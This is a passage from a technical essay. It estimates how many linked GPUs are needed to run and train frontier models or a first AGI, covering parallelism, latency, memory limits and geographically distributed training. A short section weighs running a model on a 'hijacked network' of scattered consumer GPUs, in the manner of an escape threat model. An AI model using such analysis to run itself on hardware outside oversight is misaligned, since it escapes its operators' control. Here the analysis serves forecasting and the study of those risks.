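| Kimi K3, 4-bit | H100, 80 GB | 32 | 20 |

NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B* describes the 16-GPU arrangement as one replica. A 72-GPU rack has room for four replicas. The version for Huawei's chips in vLLM's documentation uses four times as many chips, largely because each has less than a quarter of the memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as barely fitting on eight B300s. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, although the official instructions specify newer GPUs with more memory.

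The recommended system can be much larger than the minimum. According to Northflank (2026), another cloud company, Moonshot recommends a system of 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3. Nvidia's published setups for the model include one with 16 GPUs and one with 48, both of which have separate GPUs for prefill.

There is less evidence about closed models. The best-known estimate is for GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), who used to work on Microsoft's training clusters, uses the model's price to estimate how many GPUs it ran on. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's mainstream model at the time. Lockwood assumes that OpenAI's profit margin was no higher on GPT-4.5 than on GPT-4o, and that a replica of GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight H100s. If so, a replica of GPT-4.5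 needed about 15 × 8 = 120 GPUs.

I would treat this as a rough guess, because price depends on GPU time per token and not directly on the number of GPUs in a replica.

If the larger replica also produced fewer tokens per second, it could have cost 15 times as much per token with fewer than 120 GPUs. OpenAI may also have set a high price to discourage heavy use of a model it had little capacity to serve.

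Even if the estimate is right, 120 H100s have 9.6 TB of memory, the same as 34 B300s, so the model would now fit on half a rack. Lockwood adds that OpenAI withdrew the model within months, and thinks its cost was a large part of the problem. A company might well accept that cost for a first AGI, which would be far more valuable.

### Why operators exceed the minimum

The simplest reason to use more chips than the weights require is that the extra memory holds more KV caches, which allows larger batches. A replica with barely enough memory for its weights can serve few instances at once and leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused.

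More chips also read the weights faster, because each reads only its own share. Davies and colleagues calculate the best possible performance of DeepSeek-V3 on chips with 96 GB of memory. One user could get at most 52 tokens per second on eight chips and 661 on 128 chips. The whole system's maximum output rises from 44,000 to 1.5 million tokens per second, which is about 34 times as much text from 16 times as many chips.

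In mixture-of-experts models, spreading the experts over more GPUs means each GPU reads fewer experts, and each read serves more users. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* reports that DeepSeek-R1 produced up to 1.8 times as much text per GPU with its experts spread over 32 GPUs as with 8, at the same speed for each user. In vLLM's tests of Qwen3.8, throughput also rose, from 2,170 tokens per second per GPU (input and output combined) on 8 GPUs to as much as 4,300 on 16 GPUs with spread-out experts and better communication software.

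NVIDIA notes that smaller models with fewer experts benefit less from spreading them over many GPUs, because the extra communication can take more time than the faster reading saves. Prefill also benefits less. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) simulates DeepSeek-R1 on 144 GPUs, arranged as four groups of 36, two of 72 or one of 144. Decoding was fastest in the larger groups, but prefill generally did better with its experts spread over fewer GPUs. This is one reason operators often run the two steps on separate machines.

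These reasons all concern speed and cost. An operator short of GPUs could run the same model on far fewer, but more slowly and at a higher cost per token. A large replica is worth building only when it makes each instance cheaper.

### Memory as the main limit

In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026) argue that chip designers have put too much effort into arithmetic. They identify memory and the delay in sending data between chips as the main obstacles to faster decoding. From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold at 64-bit precision, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

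GPUs get their HBM in stacks of memory chips. The largest stack held 4 GiB in 2013, 24 GiB in 2022 and 64 GiB in 2026, and its bandwidth rose from 128 to 2,048 GB per second over that period. Nvidia also went from five stacks on the H100 to eight on its Rubin GPU. Eight 64 GiB stacks would hold 512 GiB, over four times the 120 GiB that five of the largest stacks could hold in 2022. If models grow more slowly than memory per GPU, each replica needs fewer GPUs even without better software.

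Ma and Patterson doubt that progress will stay this easy. A gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026. The capacity of individual memory chips is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase will take more than ten. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by keeping everything in small, very fast memory on the processor itself, but language models outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory.

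High-bandwidth flash would reduce the number of chips a replica needs more than the other alternatives Ma and Patterson recommend. It stacks flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips. One stack would hold 512 GB, against 48 GB for a comparable HBM stack, and would read data equally fast once a transfer had started. Flash takes longer to begin each read and wears out if it is rewritten too often. It therefore suits weights, which don't change while the model runs, better than the KV cache, which changes with every token, so a GPU would still need some HBM.

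They expect about ten times as much memory per machine. At that ratio, the imaginary model with 576 trillion parameters would need about 100 GPUs instead of 1,000, but it would run more slowly because it would have less total bandwidth. Their other proposals include placing processors next to the memory or stacking the two together, which would mainly speed up reading from memory and save power.

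High-bandwidth flash was still in development when they wrote. It would make a replica of the first AGI smaller only if companies had already installed it in large numbers by the time that AGI arrived.

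## Why the chips running one model must be close together

A replica that spans several chips has to move data between them for every token it generates. A language model is a stack of layers. The latest token enters the first layer as a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer changes the list and passes it on. The last layer's output determines the next token, which then enters the first layer. No layer can start until the one before it has finished, so a delay anywhere in the stack adds to the time per token.

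Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, is a convenient example because it uses all 405 billion weights for every token. It has 126 layers, and the list passed from one layer to the next has 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB at two bytes each.

### Three ways to divide a model

Tensor parallelism divides every layer among all the chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's weights and uses it to calculate a partial result. The chips then add up these results and each receives the total, an operation called an all-reduce, and they all wait until it finishes. Most systems need two all-reduces per layer, one after the attention step, in which the model looks back at earlier text, and one after the step that applies most of the weights, according to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026). Davies and colleagues assume three,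 because they also divide the earlier text among the chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, counts four for large groups of chips. At two to four per layer, Llama 405B needs between 252 and 504 all-reduces per token.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip consecutive whole layers. With nine chips, the first would hold layers 1 to 14 and send its finished 33 KB list to the second, which would hold layers 15 to 28, and so on. Each token then needs nine transfers, including the one that returns the new token to the first chip, instead of several hundred. But the chips work one after another, so a single instance runs no faster than it would on one chip with enough memory. Total output does increase, because the first chip can start on another instance as soon as it has passed on its list.

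Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models and places some of the experts on each chip. In every mixture-of-experts layer, the chips send each token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its chosen experts, then collect the results. These two exchanges per layer carry less data than tensor parallelism does in large groups. Erdil points out that adding chips adds little traffic, because a token goes to the same small number of experts however many chips there are.

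The drawback is that when many tokens need the same expert, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. vLLM uses load-balancing methods from DeepSeek to reduce this imbalance. It also splits each batch in two, so the chips can process one half while the other half's data is in transit.

Operators often combine the three methods. They might use tensor parallelism for the attention step and expert parallelism for the rest, and add pipeline parallelism if the model still doesn't fit.

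### The time one token takes

The formula from Davies and colleagues adds exchange time to the arithmetic time or the memory time, whichever is longer. With tensor parallelism, the exchange time is:

exchanges per layer × layers × delay per exchange

Suppose 128 chips run Llama 405B for one user, with each weight stored in one byte. Each chip reads 4 TB per second, so together they read 512 TB per second and get through the 405 GB of weights in 0.79 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 0.003 milliseconds, so it doesn't affect the result. Three exchanges in each of 126 layers make 378 per token, and the speed then depends on how long each one takes:

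| Delay per exchange | Exchange time per token | Total time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 microseconds | 0.08 ms | 0.87 ms | 1,150 |
| 1.5 microseconds | 0.57 ms | 1.36 ms | 740 |
| 10 microseconds | 3.8 ms | 4.6 ms | 220 |
| 100 microseconds | 38 ms | 39 ms | 26 |
| 1 millisecond | 378 ms | 379 ms | 2.6 |
| 50 milliseconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds | 0.05 |

Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds for groups this large. Their table lists 776 tokens per second for an instance with 4,000 tokens of earlier text and 743 for one with 128,000, so the simple calculation is within about 5 percent.

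More bandwidth would hardly help in this example, because sending 33 KB over a 900 GB-per-second link takes only 0.04 microseconds. Nearly all the rest of the delay is latency. Ma and Patterson note that before large language models, a trained model usually ran on a single chip, and engineers designed the networks of AI supercomputers mainly for the large transfers that training needs. Writing text one token at a time instead produces many small messages. *SiFAR* (2026) finds that for messages this small, most of the time in an all-reduce goes to confirming that every chip is ready and has finished. With few users, the chips also have too little other work to do while they wait.

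Distance between chips adds a delay that engineering cannot remove. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so each kilometre between chips adds at least that much to an exchange. The chips in the example could generate at most about 310 tokens per second if they were a kilometre apart, and about five if they were 100 kilometres apart.

### Measured delays

The assumed 1.5 microseconds is close to the best that current hardware can do. In *Every Microsecond Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured exchanges inside a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. They calculate that it takes at least 1.4 microseconds to fetch a small piece of data, write it into another GPU's memory and read it there. On four GPUs, an ordinary method from Nvidia's software took 11 microseconds, and their new code took 2.4. The fastest versions of the new code also took roughly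 2.4 microseconds on 64 GPUs. With a 2.4-microsecond delay, the 405-billion-parameter model would generate about 590 tokens per second.

Exchanges are slower on other machines. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) describes Galaxy, a system of cheaper AI chips joined in rings, on which one exchange of 64 KiB takes 15 to 21 microseconds. Each token needs hundreds of these exchanges. They would take longer if a separate computer had to start each one, so Galaxy records the full sequence of operations once and replays it for each token. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) finds that Nvidia's standard all-reduce is much faster within one server than across several, and that across servers it can be slower than older software written for scientific supercomputers.

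Memory is slower in practice too. Davies and colleagues timed one large multiplication from Llama 405B on a real H100 at 736 microseconds, when their formula had predicted 146. A detailed simulation of a commercial chip produced 283 tokens per second for the same model, compared with 495 from the formula. The 740 in the table is therefore an upper limit. Erdil reports that leading services on Nvidia hardware ran the model at roughly 56 tokens per second in 2024.

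Because of these other delays, the links also affect the speed of real systems less than the table suggests. When Shen and colleagues added their code to vLLM, each exchange on four GPUs became more than four times faster, but a 70-billion-parameter model took only 8.7 percent less time to generate each token.

A large group of chips with slow links can still generate text faster than a small group with fast links. Eight chips with a delay of 0.2 microseconds per exchange would generate about 80 tokens per second, because they need almost 13 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. The 128 chips would generate 220 tokens per second even with a delay of 10 microseconds. By the same formula, the 128 chips would lose their advantage at a delay of about 32 microseconds. An operator who wants a fast model can therefore use somewhat slower links, but can't spread the chips over several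 cities.

### Racks and large batches

With many users, each exchange between chips carries more data, so bandwidth matters again. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a set of benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the bandwidth inside a 72-GPU rack as 900 GB per second for each GPU, against 50 to 100 GB per second on the network outside. The benchmarks compared these racks with ordinary eight-GPU servers, using DeepSeek's R1 model. When each user received 60 tokens per second, a GPU in a rack produced almost three times as much text as one in a server. Both machines use the same generation of GPU, so most of the difference probably comes from the links.

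At 130 tokens per second per user, the rack's advantage almost disappeared. Running that fast requires small batches, which fit on eight GPUs and generate too little traffic to fill even the slower network. In these tests, the rack therefore mainly made text cheaper and did little to raise the top speed of a single instance.

DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reaches a similar result by calculation. It estimates that with expert parallelism over a 400-gigabit network, each exchange takes about 121 microseconds, nearly all of it spent moving data. Each token needs two exchanges in each of 61 layers, which take 14.8 milliseconds in total and set a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second for each user. With the links of a 72-GPU rack, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200.

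Expert parallelism still works without such racks. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s in 12 ordinary eight-GPU servers, which generated 22,300 tokens per second per server. *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) reports that published systems spread their experts over 72 to 320 chips, and that the largest of these groups span more than one 72-GPU rack.

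NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* promotes the 72-GPU rack as the solution, because groups of more than eight older H200 GPUs have to communicate over the slower network. NVIDIA sells the racks, but the SemiAnalysis tests support the general point. Google and Amazon had also deployed rack-scale systems by early 2026. One rack is more than enough for most current models.

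### Scattered machines

Pipelines can run a large model on machines in different cities, though slowly. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, a system that does this over the internet. Its designers rule out tensor parallelism, which needs exchanges inside every layer, and use a pipeline that sends only about 100 KB from one stage to the next. They aim for high total output on jobs that can wait, and report up to 1.76 times the output of earlier systems of this kind.

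One of those earlier systems, Petals, can use servers with only a few gigabytes of GPU memory each. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) notes that splitting a model across such servers is much faster than running all of it on one small machine, which has to keep loading weights from slower storage. *Parallax* (2025) picks a new chain of GPUs for each request, using current measurements of how long each GPU and each link takes.

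Suppose 20 people each contribute an RTX 4090 to such a network. This is the gaming card from Byrnes's estimate, with 24 GB of memory and a read speed of 1 TB per second. Together, the cards have just enough memory to hold Llama 405B at one byte per weight. Each card needs 20 milliseconds to read its share, and each transfer over the internet takes 50 milliseconds. One token therefore takes 20 × (20 + 50) = 1,400 milliseconds, so an instance generates about 0.7 tokens per second. With tensor parallelism over the same connections, a token would take 19 seconds.

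One instance would leave the cards idle most of the time, but 70 instances could keep them all busy and produce 50 tokens per second in total. Batching would raise that further. But every unfinished instance keeps its KV cache in memory while its data crosses the network, and the cards have about 75 GB left after loading the weights. Davies and colleagues put this model's cache at 15.75 GB for 64,000 tokens of text, so the cards could hold hundreds of short conversations but only four of 64,000 tokens. Four instances would produce fewer than three tokens per second in total.

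This partly answers Monroe's objection that the GPUs in a hijacked network would sit idle waiting for data, since they could stay busy if there were enough separate work to do. But his objection still holds for a system that has to think quickly or keep a long working memory, and an agent doing a skilled person's job would probably have to do both.

### Links between replicas

Erdil observes that separate replicas of a model don't have to communicate once a request has reached one of them, because running a model, unlike training it, doesn't change the weights.

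Chips running one model send each other far more data than cooperating agents need to. In the 128-chip example, each chip contributes about 33 KB to each of 378 exchanges, or 12 MB per token. At 740 tokens per second, that is roughly 9 GB per second from every chip. The text the model writes in that second is about 3 KB, so two agents that cooperate by exchanging messages could use a home internet connection, even from different continents.

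Sometimes an operator also has to move a KV cache, for example to transfer a long-running agent to another site. A full million-token cache for Qwen3.8 is 48 GB, which takes about a second to move at 50 GB per second and around a minute and a half at 0.5 GB per second. This delay occurs once per transfer, not with every token.

A company that wants to run more copies of an AGI needs more replicas, but it doesn't need to join them into one fast network. A hundred suitable racks spread across ten cities could run about as many copies as a hundred in one building. The need for tight links restricts which groups of chips can serve as a replica, but it limits the number of copies only if each replica needs more closely linked chips than existing racks and clusters provide.

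### What would make fast links more important

Generating tokens very quickly would require better links than any now in use. Llama 405B needs 378 exchanges between chips per token. At 1.4 microseconds each, these would limit it to about 1,900 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast memory. Generating 10,000 tokens per second would leave only 0.26 microseconds per exchange. Davies and colleagues conclude that such speeds will require changes to the models themselves, such as making them smaller or having them produce several tokens in parallel.

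Operators already have one such method, speculative decoding. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so several tokens share one set of exchanges. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles Llama 405B's speed at the same cost when the large model accepts 80 percent of the draft.

Faster memory would also make fast links more important, because the exchanges between chips would take up a larger share of the time. If each chip could read 30 TB per second, as Davies and colleagues assume for a future type of stacked memory, 128 chips would write about 1,490 tokens per second if each exchange took 1.5 microseconds, but about 260 if it took 10. At 10 microseconds, the larger group would be slower than groups of eight chips with very fast links, which could write about 570 tokens per second.

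Larger models are the case closest to the original argument. Adding chips to a tensor-parallel group shortens the time spent reading weights but lengthens the exchanges, so every model has a size of replica at which it runs fastest. In Erdil's detailed model, Llama 405B peaks at about 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s, even with speculative decoding. A simpler version of his model gives the best number of chips as:

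best number of GPUs = (time for one GPU to read all the weights / total exchange delay per token)<sup>2/3</sup>

The delay here is between two neighbouring chips. For GPT-4's rumoured design, the formula gives 173 H100s. For it to give 1,000, a model with the same number of layers would need to be about 14 times as large, or 25 trillion parameters at 16 bits. That is far fewer than the 144 trillion needed to fill the memory of 1,000 B300s. A first AGI might therefore run on thousands of closely linked GPUs because its owner wanted the fastest possible answers, even though it would fit on far fewer.

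Suppose instead that an AGI's weights filled 14 racks, or 1,008 B300s, and that it used every weight for every token. Each GPU would need 36 milliseconds to read its own memory. With fast links only inside each rack, the racks would form a pipeline and work one after another, so each token would take half a second. With fast links between racks as well, all 1,008 GPUs could share every layer. Each token would then take 55 milliseconds, including 378 exchanges of 50 microseconds each. That is 18 tokens per second, about nine times faster than the pipeline.

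A mixture-of-experts design would largely remove that advantage. If the model used 4 percent of its weights for each token, as Qwen3.8 does, the pipeline would take about 21 milliseconds per token for a single instance, or 47 tokens per second, without fast links between the racks. Larger batches would slow it down because they would use more of the experts. Still, an AGI that needs a thousand GPUs may be able to run on a chain of ordinary racks.

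An AGI built more like a brain could be harder to divide. If 1,000 GPUs shared 10<sup>11</sup> simulated neurons, placed without regard to which ones connect, most spikes would have to be sent to most GPUs, because each neuron has thousands of connections. At the firing rates Carlsmith uses, and with 5 bytes to identify each neuron, every GPU would receive 50 to 500 GB per second. The network between racks carries only 50 to 100 GB per second. Latency would be less of a problem, because a simulation running at human speed in one-millisecond steps has up to 1,000 microseconds for each exchange. Engineers could reduce the traffic by keeping neurons that mostly connect to one another on the same GPU.

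In all of these designs, separate replicas run independently. But if every instance kept learning and had to update one shared set of weights, the replicas would also have to exchange those updates, much as chips do during training.

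## How many linked chips training needs, and whether they must share a site

A model usually needs far more chips to train than to run, because training has to get through trillions of tokens in a few months. Each token takes about six operations for every weight the model uses: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. So the total is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

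Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mid-sized training run. Marin, an open research project, is training a mixture-of-experts model on 18 trillion tokens. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token, so training takes about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The run began around the start of September and is planned to finish on December 1. If the chips ran at 30 percent of peak speed, it would need about 1,000 H100s for the three months. The finished model, at one byte per weight, fits in the memory of seven H100s.

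The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Doing that much computation in 100 days takes about 190,000 H100s. With 1,000 H100s, it would take more than 50 years.

Developers don't want to wait even one year for a training run to finish, because better methods appear in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers who want to keep up that pace will have to add chips faster or spread each run over more clusters.

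### How copies of a model learn together

The simplest way to use so many chips is data parallelism. The developer puts a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and gives each copy different text. One training step then goes like this:

1. Each copy predicts every next token in its share of the text.
2. It works backwards through its layers to calculate a gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction of change that would have reduced its errors.
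3. The copies average their gradients in an all-reduce.
4. Every copy makes the same change to its weights, so they all stay identical.

Within each copy, the chips divide the model and exchange data much as they do when running it. The all-reduce between copies, by contrast, is very large but happens only once per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that each copy must receive about two numbers per weight in the model. For Marin's model, that would be about 2 TB per step at two bytes per number.

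The copies also have to wait for one another, so if one group of chips is slow or breaks down, the others stop until it catches up or the software drops it.

### The critical batch size

The batch is the text that all the copies process in one step. Doubling the number of copies doubles the batch, which shortens training only if the larger batch lets the model learn more in each step.

A gradient is an estimate from a sample of text. When the sample is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch allows nearly twice as much progress per step. When the sample is already large, more text hardly changes the estimate. The critical batch size is roughly where the benefit starts to run out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research at OpenAI:

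progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger raises this to 91 percent, so ten times as many chips make training only 1.8 times faster.

Nobody knows what the critical batch size will be for much larger models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 4 million tokens for most of their calculations, though DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million for its V3 model. The critical size seems to grow as models improve, since a better model makes subtler errors and needs more text to detect them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, on theoretical grounds, that it grows with about the sixth root of the training computation. Researchers at DeepSeek measured something closer to the cube root. For a run with a million times as much computation, the batch would be about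 10 times as large under the first estimate and 100 times under the second.

### The shortest possible training run

Because the steps have to happen in order, there is a minimum time for any training run:

shortest duration = (training tokens / batch size) × shortest time per step

Extra chips can't shorten a training step indefinitely, because each layer must wait for the one before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. They allow 9 microseconds for each, about half for starting the calculation on the chip and half for communication. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.

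About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 440 trillion weights, which would take 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP to train. A larger run could not finish in three months, no matter how many of these chips the developer bought.

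Efficiency starts to fall long before that. As more chips share the same batch, each does less arithmetic for every byte it moves, and eventually the processors wait for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated clusters of ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers. In a three-month run, utilization fell below 80 percent of what one GPU can sustain alone once training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for models that use every weight and 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> for mixture-of-experts models. A developer could still train a larger model by adding chips, but would waste a growing share of their capacity.

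In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI put the hard limit, which it calls the "latency wall", between 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. It assumed a nine-month training run and initial batches of 60 million tokens, both of which raise the limit. But it also assumed delays of 290 to 440 microseconds per layer in each step, against 36 in the other calculation, because messages have to cross a large network of servers. The two results are close partly because they share a method, and Epoch AI took its figure for the delay inside a chip from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, so I would not count them as independent confirmation.

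Batch size matters most, since doubling it raises the hard limit fourfold. If batches can grow as fast as DeepSeek's measurements suggest, efficiency would hold up to about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Better hardware would help less. If every delay were cut by a factor of ten and links across the whole cluster were as fast as those inside a server, efficiency would hold up to about 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

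Grok 4's training run was about 40 times smaller than the size at which efficiency starts to fall, and 40,000 times smaller than the hard limit. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but the leading companies keep the figures secret. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, speculatively estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and a model known as Spud are the first big enough to make full use of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

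The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If that growth continues from Grok 4, a run would reach 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in late 2027 and 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> in early 2032. Developers may run out of money first, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 GPU rental prices. If the first AGI arrives within a few years, its developers might have to train somewhat less efficiently, but they are unlikely to reach the latency wall.

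### Training across several sites

Chips that share a layer of a model can't be in different cities, but copies of the model in training exchange gradients only once per step. A step in a large run can last several seconds, and light can travel across a continent and back through optical fibre in a small fraction of that time.

Companies already train this way over shorter distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centres 1,000 km apart. Both examples come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which works out what a far larger version would need.

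Epoch AI's hypothetical training run would use 10 gigawatts of power, more than any US power plant can supply. It would be split between 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and linked by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would hold 51,000 racks, or about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days they could do 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4 took. The model would have 72 trillion weights, use 4 trillion of them for each token and train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

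Epoch AI assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradients takes about 190 milliseconds more if each link carries 6 petabits per second. Even if training pauses during each exchange, the exchanges add less than 5 percent to the length of the run.

A network carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But it would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks.

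The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller models. If the largest useful batch were DeepSeek's 63 million tokens, the run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. The same exchange would then make training take up to 80 percent longer. Nearly all of the exchange time is spent moving data, so the company could cut this to about 10 percent with a much larger network. Alternatively, it could overlap the exchange with the next step's calculations.

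Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get the power for it. A long network adds points of failure, and laying fibre across several states takes many permits. A single site also lets a company adopt any future training method that needs more communication. For clusters of more than 10 gigawatts, however, Epoch expects companies to build several smaller sites and link them. Microsoft already plans to train models across several regions.

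### Exchanging updates less often

A developer can use much slower links if each copy of the model trains for many steps between exchanges with the others. The best-known method, DiLoCo, came from Google DeepMind in 2023. Each site trains its own copy on its own text for, say, 100 steps, then calculates how much each weight has changed from the shared starting point. The sites average these changes, treat the average as one large gradient and use it to update the shared model, which becomes the next starting point.

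With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send about 500 times less data. But their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each learned separately. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training at eight sites instead of one affects the model as much as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, which nobody has tried, the effect would equal a sixfold cut in computation.

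Plain DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes most of that waiting. Each site sends the shared model one piece at a time while it continues to train. A central program combines the updates that have arrived and leaves out sites that are late or broken.

A test of the method simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, where each chip breaks down about once a year and so one fails every 26 seconds. With conventional training, the cluster did useful work for 58 percent of the available chip time, even with software that could drop broken chips and continue. With training split across eight separate groups, that figure rose to 88 percent, and training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The resulting models did about equally well on standard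 tests, averaging 69.7 and 69.8 on the text tests.

Fast links between copies may therefore be a disadvantage in very large runs if their software stops the whole run when one part fails. But the largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, and the longest run took about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The method might lose more performance at larger scale, although Douillard and colleagues found that it compared better with conventional training as models grew.

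### Training over the internet

Training over ordinary internet connections is much harder. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with standard data parallelism over home connections, at 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years. Several groups have still trained sizeable models over the internet by exchanging updates rarely and compressing them.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such runs. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run, and at least 70 contributed in total.

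Each copy trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, between exchanges. It then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, with two bits for the size of each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. With connections of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, an exchange took 70 seconds, so the GPUs were training 94.5 percent of the time. The equivalent figure was about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on up to 112 H100s in 2024.

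Those percentages count only the time GPUs spend waiting, not any learning lost because the copies drift apart or discard small changes. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which learned from almost twice as many tokens in a conventional data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 led 84.3 to 80.6. The models learned from different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of slow links, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

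Other projects have had mixed results. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls the company's 40-billion-parameter Consilience run the largest of its kind at the time and presents it mainly as proof that the method works. Lidin and colleagues measured the model at 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the score expected from random guessing.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over connections of one gigabit per second, eight months before Covenant-72B. In March 2026, it began retraining the model in public and promised to release the weights and test results. The parameter count alone doesn't show how much training the first version received.

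All these runs are far smaller than the largest ones in data centres. The table's compute figures come from the six-operations formula for runs with known token counts, and from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The last column shows how many H100s could do the same work in 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed.

| Model | Links between copies | Training FLOP | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
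| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Internet | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 |
| INTELLECT-1, 10B (2024) | Internet | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 23 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Internet | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 110 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 180 |
| Marin 535B (2026) | Data centre | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 960 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Data centre | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 190,000 |

The company Pluralis uses a different method for the first model in the table, splitting the model itself between participants as a pipeline so that nobody needs enough memory for a whole copy. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* also lists a 13-billion-parameter model from September 2026, but that model was trained on only 62 billion tokens as a test of new software.

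Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet is technically possible at the scale of the largest runs, and that the difficulty is getting enough chips. The computation used in internet training projects had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, fast enough to catch up with the largest runs in five or six years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days at its peak, about 1/25 of what Grok 4's training took. A company that can afford enough chips for a first AGI can also afford to put them in data centres linked by private fibre.

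### Lockwood's case against the largest clusters

Lockwood argues that the best models no longer need the largest clusters. He used to work at Microsoft and now works for VAST Data, which sells data storage systems for AI. In a talk he posted in May 2026, he contrasts two OpenAI projects. Microsoft built an enormous supercomputer to train GPT-4's successor, which became the short-lived GPT-4.5. Around the same time, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which impressed users far more. Lockwood believes OpenAI trained that model on a smaller, older machine.

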